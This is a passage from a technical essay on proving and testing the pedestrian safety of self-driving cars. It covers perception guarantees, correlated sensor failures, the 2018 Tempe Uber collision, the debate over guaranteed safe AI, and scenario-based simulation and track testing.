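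The 95% applies to a single estimate, and Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole run to future work. One obstacle is that the shield makes the robot visit some positions on the taxiway more often than others. The calibration images came from random positions, so they are not exchangeable with the images the robot sees during a shielded run. The researchers suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield switched on and repeating the process, but they have not tested this. They also prove a bound for whole runs with perfect perception, but it is weak. With a 10% risk allowed at each step, the strictest setting in their experiments, the bound allows up to 96% of 30-step runs to fail.

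Some end-to-end systems output no distance or position that a contract or an error limit could refer to. For these systems, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) presents a way to predict safety directly from recent images. The software forecasts the probability that a vehicle will remain safe over the next few moments, and conformal methods are used to calibrate this probability. If the calibration is good, the vehicle stays safe in about 90% of the cases where the forecast is 90%. The forecast could be used to trigger slowing down, but it does not show that slowing down will be enough.

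### What the researchers tested

None of these studies tested a full-size car among pedestrians.

| Study | Vehicle | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues, 2023 | Car on a grid of cells, with detection rates from real street images | One, who never moves |
| Miao and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated car following another vehicle | None |
| Geng and colleagues, 2025 | Mountain Car and a model of a small racing car | None |
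| Scarbro and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated robot standing in for an aircraft | None |
| Peper and colleagues, 2025 | Artificial route-following task and Mountain Car | None |
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated racing car, simulated pole balanced on a cart, and small physical cars | None |

Mountain Car needed 256 hours of computing even though it has only two state variables, position and speed. A street with several pedestrians has many more, and each pedestrian can change direction. Perception contracts have come closer to practical use in aviation. Quanta Magazine reported in January 2024 that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aircraft. A contract is much easier to write for a runway than for a street, because a runway's shape is known and there should be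 no pedestrians on it.

Developers also retrain their networks on new data, and each version makes different errors. Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs between versions as an open problem. Engineers can reuse the correctness proof for a contract if the contract is unchanged, but they have to measure the new network's conformance again. They can easily run the new network on old recordings. However, a car using it might brake earlier or later than the car that made the recordings, and its sensors would then record the pedestrian from distances and angles missing from the old data.

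## When the guarantee stops holding: unfamiliar conditions and shared failures

In the three-look example, the chance that the car fails to detect the woman in time is one in 500 only if the misses are independent. If they share a cause, such as a dark coat at night, the car fails to detect her far more often.

### Errors with a common cause

Suppose the coat causes all the misses, so that whenever the detector misses the woman at 20 m, it has already missed her at 35 m and 50 m. The chance that it misses her at all three distances then equals the miss rate at 20 m, which is 0.05, or one approach in 20, instead of 0.002.

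Even a rare shared cause of misses can greatly raise the chance that every look fails. Suppose 1% of pedestrians wear clothes that hide them from the detector at every distance, while misses of everyone else are independent. The miss rates for the separate looks can still be 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, but the car now misses 1.1% of pedestrians on all three looks, nearly six times the 0.2% expected if all misses were independent. Counting misses image by image will not reveal this increase, so engineers have to record whole approaches and count those in which every look failed.

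The same problem affects cars with several kinds of sensor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for redundancy, using the example of a car that detects objects separately by lidar, camera and radar. If two components each fail at most once in *n* trials, both fail together at most once in *n*² trials, provided their failures are independent.

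Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this argument to make their target of 10⁻⁹ per hour testable. Checking such a rate directly would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving, which they compare to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They propose three subsystems, each built separately on a different technology. Each decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority.

They don't require complete independence. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the events that two subsystems make the same kind of mistake, the condition is

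P(*r*₁ and *r*₂) ≤ *c* · P(*r*₁) · P(*r*₂).

Independent subsystems satisfy this with *c* = 1. A larger *c* allows joint mistakes to happen up to *c* times as often as they would by chance. The condition must hold for every pair of subsystems, and separately for missed dangers and for "ghosts", which are dangers that do not exist.

Suppose each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability at most *p* per hour. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most 3*cp*². The same limit applies to ghosts, which gives 6*cp*² in total. With *c* = 1, the car still meets the target if each subsystem makes each kind of mistake once in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ hours of data are enough, because engineers can test each subsystem separately.

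The weak point is easier to see in a car that relies on two systems to catch each other's misses. If each system misses a danger with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the misses are independent, both miss it with probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If 1% of each system's misses instead have a cause that makes the other miss too, the joint rate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about 300 times too high, and it raises *c* in the formula from 1 to about 300.

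A test of 10⁵ hours would almost certainly not reveal this. Each system would miss about three dangers in that time, but the expected number of joint misses is 0.03. Engineers would have to record about 3 million hours, on average, to see one joint miss. The data that confirm the separate miss rates therefore give almost no information about *c*, and the whole saving depends on *c*.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from physics, without measuring *c*, that it should be small. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera may miss an object, while a lidar may report one that isn't there because droplets reflect its laser. They add that many such false detections would make the car drive slowly, so an emergency stop in fog would be less dangerous.

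This is a fair argument about weather, though fog also weakens the light returning to a lidar and can make it miss a distant pedestrian. It does not cover causes outside the sensors. A parked van hides a child from both the camera and the lidar. Two networks may both have learned from recordings with hardly any wheelchair users, and the same tracking program may process every sensor's output. Majority voting adds another risk, because two sensors that miss a pedestrian outvote a third that detects her. If the car braked whenever any sensor reported danger, it would fail to brake for her only if all three missed her, but it would also brake for every false detection.

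### Random error and ignorance

In a comment on David Manheim's essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is random error in familiar conditions. For example, a detector might miss 5% of pedestrians at 20 m on dry evenings because posture and lighting vary. Engineers can measure this, and Dietterich considers the problem solved. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the situation. If the detector has never processed an image of someone crossing on a new kind of electric scooter, no measured miss rate applies to that person.

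Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers test a system and those in which people use it, can involve either kind. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in good conditions and 5% on wet nights. If wet nights make up 2% of the test recordings, the overall miss rate is 0.2%. In a winter when they make up 30% of encounters, the same detector misses 1.6%, about eight times as many. A developer who knows both rates can correct for the new mixture, but has no rate to use for the scooter rider.

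Self-driving cars can also change road conditions by their presence. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a good test record may stop being valid if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. Pedestrians could adapt too, stepping out sooner once they learn that the cars always stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to test perception on recordings from human drivers, and assume that any reasonable way of driving has only a minor effect on what the sensors record. This assumption may hold for parked cars and buildings, but it is less convincing for pedestrians, whose decision to cross may depend on how the car drives.

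A car could slow down when it receives unfamiliar input, provided that it can recognise such input. A novelty detector tries to recognise it. A network turns the image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a program then estimates how many familiar images have similar numbers. If there are too few, the detector raises an alarm.

Dietterich says this works when the representation separates unfamiliar things from familiar ones, but he believes nobody can guarantee that it will. If a network has learned to recognise pedestrians mainly by their legs, its representation of a woman in a floor-length cloak might resemble that of a post box. The program would then find thousands of similar images and raise no alarm. Dietterich recommends using vision models trained on very broad collections of images, so that the representation captures all the variation already known.

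Engineers can measure a novelty detector's false alarms much more easily than its misses. At ten images a second, one false alarm an hour means flagging one familiar image in 36,000, and engineers can set the detector's threshold for that rate using ordinary recordings. To measure misses, they need examples of unfamiliar situations, and they can collect only those that someone has already met or imagined. A detector might flag 90% of the wheelchairs, costumes and scooters that engineers kept out of its training data. That result is good evidence of how well it detects those things, but it doesn't show that the detector will flag 90% of all unfamiliar situations. An alarm is a good reason for the car to slow down, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the car is interpreting the street correctly.

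### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The operator behind the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB's final report reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data, which show no sensor or system fault during the trip.

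Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
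| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. Two positions a second apart would have shown the woman walking across the road, but the software kept reclassifying her and discarding her earlier positions.

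Even the correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

The car planned, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer right around the woman, whom it treated as a stationary object. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 m/s², the most that Uber allowed the software to use. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so in such an emergency the software held off braking for one second, about 19 m of travel, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the software still could not prevent the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned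 a gentle slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake fully when that would only reduce the force of an impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. With both limits, a car at 20 m/s needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking more than two seconds before reaching her. At that moment the software was still predicting a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

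Several assumptions from the earlier proofs failed here. The changing labels would break any perception contract that covers what an object is and how it is moving. A contract about position alone may well have held, since the sensors located her throughout. When the software predicted that she would stand still, it in effect set her top speed at zero, so her real path lay outside the set of places it allowed for. Its prediction that a bicycle would keep to its lane assumed that people follow traffic rules, and the software did not drop that assumption when she moved sideways. The one-second wait and the slow build-up of braking broke the assumptions about the delay *ρ* and the braking rate *b*. A proof with *ρ* = 0.2 s and *b* = 7 m/s² could be correct, but it would not apply to this car.

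A passive safety rule would not have depended on classifying the pedestrian correctly. Assuming the same delay and brakes, and a top speed of 2 m/s for anything near the road, the car would have had to start braking about 39 m from her, roughly two seconds before the impact, and would have stopped about 6 m short of her. This is a strong argument for basing the safety rule on an object's position and an assumed top speed, and using classification only to add caution.

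Uber's backups were also less independent than they may have looked. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But people are poor at monitoring automation, and research that NTSB cites found that they are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A developer therefore can't estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the software's failure rate by an alert driver's, because reliable software makes the driver less alert. Uber had earlier removed a second operator from its test cars.

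The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's radars, so each could have misread the other's signals, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

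After the collision, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together. It also kept objects' past positions when their classification changed, added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, and removed the one-second wait. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through newer software, which classified the woman correctly at 88 m and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a collision it already understood. The result supports the repair but gives little evidence of how the software would handle other situations its designers left out.

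The situation was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had sometimes encountered people crossing between junctions, and their training covered this. But the software's model of the street did not include such crossings.

### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI to provide guarantees built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model. The world model should cover every future effect that matters for safety and err on the side of caution where feasible. Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model.

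Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proof only moves the problem, because the developer still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather have people work directly on what could go wrong and why. Nora Ammann, a co-author of Dalrymple's paper, quotes a related objection from Andrew Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson argues that proofs apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world and need detailed data about its starting state. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee about the onboard software but not about the landing.

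The Tempe crash supports both critics. Uber's car might have been provably safe in a model where unknown objects stand still and bicycles keep to their lanes. However, a proof would have required somebody to write those assumptions down, and a reviewer who knew the street could have rejected them. The direct approach that Hatfield-Dodds prefers could have exposed the same gap, since Uber already trained its operators for people crossing between junctions. Both methods require somebody to compare the known hazards with the software's assumptions.

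Ammann replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. It may contain only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof can rely on that claim if it is true. She calls such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. The proof also doesn't need complete data about the starting state, because it covers a range of possibilities.

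This is a good answer for pedestrian movement, which reachable sets already handle this way, and for errors in measured distance, provided those errors have a reliable limit.

It works much less well for missed detections. If perception can miss anyone at any distance, a sound model must always allow for a person directly in front of the car, so the car can never move. To let it move, the developer must assume that perception reports everyone within a certain distance, or that it fails only at a certain rate. That assumption comes from measurements, so the difficulty that Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson describe remains, but it affects a smaller part of the problem.

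Ammann's own example has a similar gap. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that it has no certified limit on its error. A robot can misjudge an occasional ball and still win, so success at table tennis is poor evidence that an approximation is accurate enough for a self-driving car on a street.

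She also proposes a runtime monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to more cautious behaviour when they disagree. In Tempe, the woman's movement contradicted the prediction that she would stand still. A monitor could have detected this within a second, but only if it had kept its own record of objects' past positions, which Uber's software discarded. A monitor also cannot help when no sensor has detected the pedestrian, because there is no observation to compare.

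Dietterich goes further, writing that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require the car to measure its own ignorance perfectly. He applies this to movement as well as perception, since companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport and their riders' paths vary widely. Manheim accepts the general claim but argues that it does not rule out his narrower aim of cars that do not cause accidents. He compares this to proving software secure against known technical attacks, which serves its purpose even though a fraudster can still trick an employee.

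Manheim's reply works for a person who leaps out from behind a van, because his claim never covered that collision, but not for someone who crosses lawfully on a new kind of scooter that the car's network fails to recognise. In that case, the car's perception is at fault. Manheim's claim makes an exception for accidents that happen when sensors are wrong, and he treats estimating hardware reliability as a solved problem. That is reasonable for a lidar that burns out, but engineers have no comparable failure rate for a network's errors on a kind of road user missing from all its data, so they cannot calculate how often the exception will apply.

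But Dietterich's argument is no reason to prefer testing to proof, because testing is limited too, covering only the conditions that engineers have sampled. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will shift. Ammann points out that every approach to safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that her approach at least makes those beliefs explicit.

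Dietterich suggests measuring progress by how far developers can reduce the assumptions behind a proof. Uber could have replaced the assumption that people cross only at crosswalks with an assumed maximum speed for pedestrians, and a higher maximum would cover scooter riders too. The assumption that the perception system detects everybody within stopping distance will be much harder to reduce, because developers first have to find the people their detectors miss.

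## Testing with pedestrian scenarios

When engineers do not know which pedestrians a car will fail to detect, they can test it in many situations and record which ones make it fail. They run most of these tests in simulation and repeat a few on a track.

### One scenario at three levels

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes scenarios at three levels, taken from the German research project PEGASUS. A functional scenario is described in words. A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, and a concrete scenario gives each quantity one value, so that anyone can repeat the test. The values in this example are invented.

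| Level | A child and a parked van |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car drives down a residential street, and a child runs into the road from behind a parked van |
| Logical | Car's speed 5–11 m/s; child's speed 1–4 m/s; child comes into view 4–30 m ahead; gap between van and car's path 0.5–2 m; child's height 0.9–1.5 m; tyre friction 0.3–0.8 |
| Concrete | 8 m/s; 3 m/s; 8 m; 1 m; 1.2 m; 0.7 |

Suppose the car's software takes half a second to detect the child and start braking. The car needs 8.6 m to stop, but her line is only 8 m ahead, and the car reaches it after 1.2 seconds. By then the child has run 3 m. If the car's path is 2 m wide, she left it after one second, so the test ends without a collision. A child running at 2 m/s would still be in the path, and the car would hit her at 3 m/s. Few engineers would guess without running both tests that the slower child is in more danger.

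Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, lets engineers write a logical scenario as a short program. The main part of a simplified program for the child could look like this:

```
child = Pedestrian ahead of van by 0.5,
    facing 90 deg relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior RunAcross,
    with runSpeed (1, 4),
    with appearDistance (4, 30)
```

When the program contains a pair of numbers in brackets, Scenic picks a value from that range, with every value equally likely. Each run therefore produces a new concrete scenario. Engineers can also add conditions, for example that the van must hide the child at the start.

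Testing every combination of values in a logical scenario becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Six parameters with ten values each require a million tests. At 20 seconds per test, these would take one computer 231 days, or a thousand computers less than six hours. Adding four more parameters with ten values each, such as the sun's angle and the colour of the child's coat, would increase the time for a thousand computers to more than six years. Even then, the tests would miss a failure that occurs only between two of the ten values.

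Waymo's engineers reduce the number of scenarios by leaving out differences they expect not to matter. For instance, if a vehicle pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, they treat a road with five lanes in that direction like a road with two. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing every possible appearance of the objects in a scene could require hundreds to thousands of times as many scenarios. They rely on separate tests of the perception system to cover differences in appearance, so the scenario results for one child dummy apply to other children only if those tests are good.

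### Choosing which tests to run

Waymo's engineers check their list of test scenarios against US crash databases. They then set realistic speeds and accelerations using video studies of human drivers, dashcam footage and recordings from Waymo's own cars. They need the extra data because crash databases contain little about the seconds before impact and undercount some kinds of collision.

Driving data also show how a new area differs from those where the cars already drive. When Waymo prepared to expand from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, its cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Crowds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in the suburbs. Scooter and skateboard riders moving fast and close to the car were 17 times as common in the new areas. Waymo's engineers added tests in which someone breaks away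 from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

Software can generate new crashes similar to recorded ones, but the road users in them may behave implausibly. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that two earlier generators produced drivers who hardly reacted just before impact. Testers learn little about the car from a collision with a simulated person who behaves as no real person would.

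Past crashes mostly involve human drivers, and a self-driving car may fail in different situations. A program can look for these situations by searching for the lowest safety margin, the number from signal temporal logic that measures how close a run came to breaking the rule. If the margin falls from 3 m to 1 m when the child's speed drops from 3 to 2.5 m/s, the program tries speeds near 2.5 m/s next. This usually takes far fewer runs than trying every combination. But the program can keep testing similar scenarios and miss a lower margin elsewhere, so a search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety.

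The scenario with the lowest margin may also be very unlikely, such as a child sprinting across ice just as the camera fails. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes how a learning program chooses disturbances, such as sensor errors, step by step and searches for the most probable sequence that ends in a collision. Suppose the car hits a child if she runs at 6 m/s, which happens once in 1,000 approaches, or if the detector misses her in two successive images, which happens once in 200. The program should report the double miss, because it is five times as likely.

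This requires a probability for every disturbance. Moss and colleagues estimate the probabilities of sensor errors from repeated simulations. They tested simple models of drivers, mainly in a two-dimensional simulator, so their results are better evidence about the search method than about any real car.

Waymo uses a fixed library of scenarios to compare software releases. If a search picked different tests for each release, the engineers could not tell whether the car had improved or the tests had become easier. They use other simulations to look for unknown failures, including replays of large amounts of recorded driving.

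### Testing rare events more often

A search can find a failure without showing how often it would happen. To estimate the rate, engineers can make dangerous events common in the tests and then correct for having done so, a method called importance sampling. The estimate from *n* tests is

P(collision) ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *C*(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th test, and *C*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The tested situation has probability *p* in real traffic and *q* in the tests, so the test's weight is *p*/*q*.

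Suppose a child runs out at the last moment on one approach in 10,000, and the car hits her in a fifth of those cases. The true collision rate is then one in 50,000, so engineers who tested ordinary traffic would need 500,000 runs to see about ten collisions. If they instead make the child run out in half of the tests, 1,000 tests contain about 500 such events and 100 collisions. To correct for the higher frequency, they weight each collision by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 50,000 again.

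The correction works only if *q* is above zero for every situation that could lead to a collision. If the tests never include a child on a scooter, the estimate leaves out every collision with one. The estimate also depends on *p*. If children run out twice as often as the engineers assumed, the true rate of those collisions is twice the estimate, however many tests the engineers run.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move and which move to make. Most moments of a drive contain no danger, so they removed those from the training data and the network learned from the rest.

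In simulations of a 400 m stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in ordinary traffic and once in 310 with the trained vehicles. After reweighting, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the experiment. Feng and colleagues wanted to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, which takes about 190 million tests in ordinary traffic, enough to produce about 30 crashes. Their method needed 91,000 tests on average, about 2,100 times fewer. They also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks, where 156 and 117 tests were enough. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, about 10⁵ times as many.

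All the other road users in these experiments were vehicles. The method should work for pedestrians too, but its result would depend on an estimate of how often children run out from behind vans, and there are far fewer recordings of that than of vehicles changing lanes.

### Repeating simulated failures on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* tested whether pedestrian failures found in simulation also happen with a real car. The team built a detailed virtual copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and ran the open-source driving software Apollo in it. Their Scenic program describes the scenario from the earlier section on safety properties, in which the car turns right past a hesitating pedestrian. The tests varied when she starts walking, how far she gets before she stops, and how long she hesitates.

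The researchers ran Apollo in 1,294 simulations, with values drawn at random and evenly from ranges they chose. About 2% of the runs broke the rule that the centre of the car must stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian. These unsafe runs did not follow a simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed. Mitra and colleagues class the guarantees from this kind of testing as statistical. The 2% failure rate depends on the chosen ranges and the even sampling, so it does not estimate how often Apollo would fail on a street.

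The researchers then picked seven of the simulated tests and ran them 23 times on the real site, using a Lincoln sedan and a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the eight runs that simulation predicted to be unsafe, five (62.5%) were unsafe on the track. Of those predicted to be safe, 93.3% were safe. These results are encouraging for finding faults, but there is too little data to estimate the rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the share of predicted failures that also fail on the track is about 24% to 91%.

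The one unsafe run that had been predicted to be safe was a near miss. The car's centre came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. In another test, the smallest distance varied from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs, partly because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Even after the researchers fed the measured timings back into the simulator, the simulated and real paths differed too much for a guarantee in simulation to apply to the real car.

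The recordings showed why the car failed in the six unsafe runs. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four other runs, its planner kept switching between letting the pedestrian cross and going first. In the sixth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Better detection would therefore have fixed only one of the six failures.

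Track tests are slow. Eight people spent half a day setting up this scenario and another half day on about 25 runs.

### The attentive driver as a pass mark

No car can avoid every collision, so a test needs a rule for which collisions count as failures. Waymo compares its car with NIEON, a computer model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. The model's response time is based on data from human drivers, and is longer when a surprising event takes longer to unfold. To set the pass mark, Waymo uses a version of the model that responds faster in tests with pedestrians and cyclists than in tests with vehicles.

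In the earlier example, the car at 8 m/s needs 8.6 m to stop. Suppose the model driver has the same brakes but takes 0.8 seconds to respond, and so needs 11.1 m. If the child stays in the car's path, both stop in time when she appears 20 m ahead, and neither does when she appears 4 m ahead. Their results differ only in tests where she appears between 8.6 m and 11.1 m ahead. Waymo's engineers check whether a group of scenarios can reveal such differences by making the model driver respond faster and slower. If its collision rate in that group hardly changes, they add more scenarios to the group.

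To pass, the car must have no more collisions than the model, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury, both within each group of similar scenarios and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. A collision counts as likely to cause serious injury if the estimated chance of such injury is at least 10% for an adult pedestrian or 1.5% for a child. Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that the car passed on both measures, but they give no collision counts, so outsiders cannot tell by how much.

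The driver model is a demanding standard in one sense, because it never looks away and every human driver sometimes does. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. But Waymo chose how quickly the model responds, and *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that the estimated share of preventable collisions depends strongly on which driver model the tester uses.

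That paper also points out that comparing totals lets a car do worse than the modelled driver in some situations if it does better in others. Waymo limits this by requiring a pass in each of 35 groups, but a car could pass and still hit a child whom the model would have avoided. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require a win in every scenario, partly because the model simulates braking and swerving to each side and then keeps the best result, which no human can do. That is a good reason to allow some losses, but a developer should still list and explain every scenario in which the car hits a pedestrian and the model does not.

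Collision counts can also mislead. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions than the old one. The engineers found that the old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since the car still met the pass mark. They may well be right, but they made this judgement after the metric had got worse, and such decisions need an independent reviewer.

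The pass mark covers only how the car responds to a surprise, so it doesn't settle whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly, which was the question in Santa Monica.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

Older simulators are built like video games. *WorldOcc* (2026) notes that road users in the widely used simulator CARLA can react to the car, but the images are synthetic. Newer simulators learn from recordings. Some reconstruct a recorded street in 3D and redraw it from wherever the car goes, while others use a neural network to generate video of what happens next. Both kinds produce much more realistic images, but this does not guarantee that the test results are realistic.

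Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how well driving software perceives a reconstructed street. One system's detection score was 0.380 on real images and 0.265 on their simulated ones, and the six other methods they compared did no better. A car may therefore miss a simulated pedestrian that it would detect on a real street.

The simulator's images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded route. Li and colleagues therefore trust a moment only if the car's heading is within 10° of the recording and the car is close enough to the route for its detector to keep most of its accuracy. In tests of four driving systems, 64% of the collisions that were the car's fault happened at trusted moments. The simulator may have caused some of the rest.

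The behaviour of other road users also affects test results. When simulated vehicles repeated their recorded movements, 195 of 656 test drives ended in a collision that was not the tested car's fault, mostly because a vehicle behind failed to brake. When those vehicles could react, the number fell to 9. Li and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

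The choice of simulated pedestrian also affects test results. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) tested two driving systems with CARLA's standard pedestrian and with one modelled on human behaviour. The standard pedestrian caused several collisions and the human-like one caused none. The second result is more realistic if most people wait for a safe gap, but a test that includes only sensible pedestrians omits cases such as a child crossing without looking.

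In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), driving software made the same decision to go or stop on real and generated images in 99.0% of frames, which is good evidence for the new simulators. But most frames of ordinary driving are easy, and the other 1% could be the ones in which someone steps into the road. If so, the simulator is useless for testing pedestrian safety, so developers should report agreement separately for frames with pedestrians stepping into the road.

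Driving datasets contain almost no collisions, so a simulator trained on them mostly learns situations that end well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two such simulators, Vista and GEM, by having them continue 100 recorded accidents from half a second before impact. Vista produced a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In the other scenes, the simulated car often slowed down or stopped even though its given path led to a crash, and sometimes the other road user vanished. A developer who tested a car this way could record a pass because the simulator had removed the danger.

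Adding accident videos to the training data largely fixed this. The researchers' new simulator produced a collision in 86% of the same scenes, and in 8% of similar scenes that had ended safely. They also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy that crossed in plain view or from behind a parked car. At 30 moments when the dummy was crossing, software used a simulator to compare braking with driving on. It chose to brake every time with the new simulator, but only 30% of the time with Vista. These were six slow trials on one route, but they support a simple check. Any developer can give a simulator the last half second before real collisions with pedestrians and count how many it reproduces.

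### Fitting the car to the test

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers may "overfit" a car to its scenarios, so that it passes them without driving safely in others. They call arguments that success in one scenario carries over to similar ones "weak at best". Waymo's engineers can run the library on individual software changes during development. This helps them catch mistakes early, but it could also lead to overfitting because it gives them many chances to tune the car to those tests.

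Changing the values in a scenario does a little to keep the software from learning the test. A Scenic program can give the child a different speed and starting point for every software release, but the scenario will still involve a child and a van. Withholding whole scenarios from the engineers who tune the software is a stronger safeguard. *Fail2Drive* (2026) measures the problem by pairing each altered route with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic. A car that does well on the familiar route and badly on the altered one has probably learned the familiar route. The benchmark runs in the CARLA simulator, and its developers do not argue that the results carry over to real roads.

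Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object that a simulator validated for one version of the software may be wrong for the next. Waymo responds by repeating the validation before each launch of driverless service. It runs about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software it tested in simulation. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one, so that the simulator's errors tend to make the car look less safe than it is.

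This is a good check for common errors, but it only partly answers the objection, which concerned far rarer ones. Even if all 70 runs agreed, the simulator could still be wrong in about 4% of such scenarios.

How much the difference between simulated and real traffic matters depends on what the developer claims. Waymo uses its scenarios to find weaknesses and to compare the car with the model driver, and an imperfect simulator can still be useful for both. It does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur or use them to estimate a crash rate. The difference is a more serious problem for the method of Feng and colleagues, which does produce a crash rate. Reweighting makes that rate correct for the simulated traffic, but cannot correct for how that traffic differs from the real street.

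### Estimating what the library lacks

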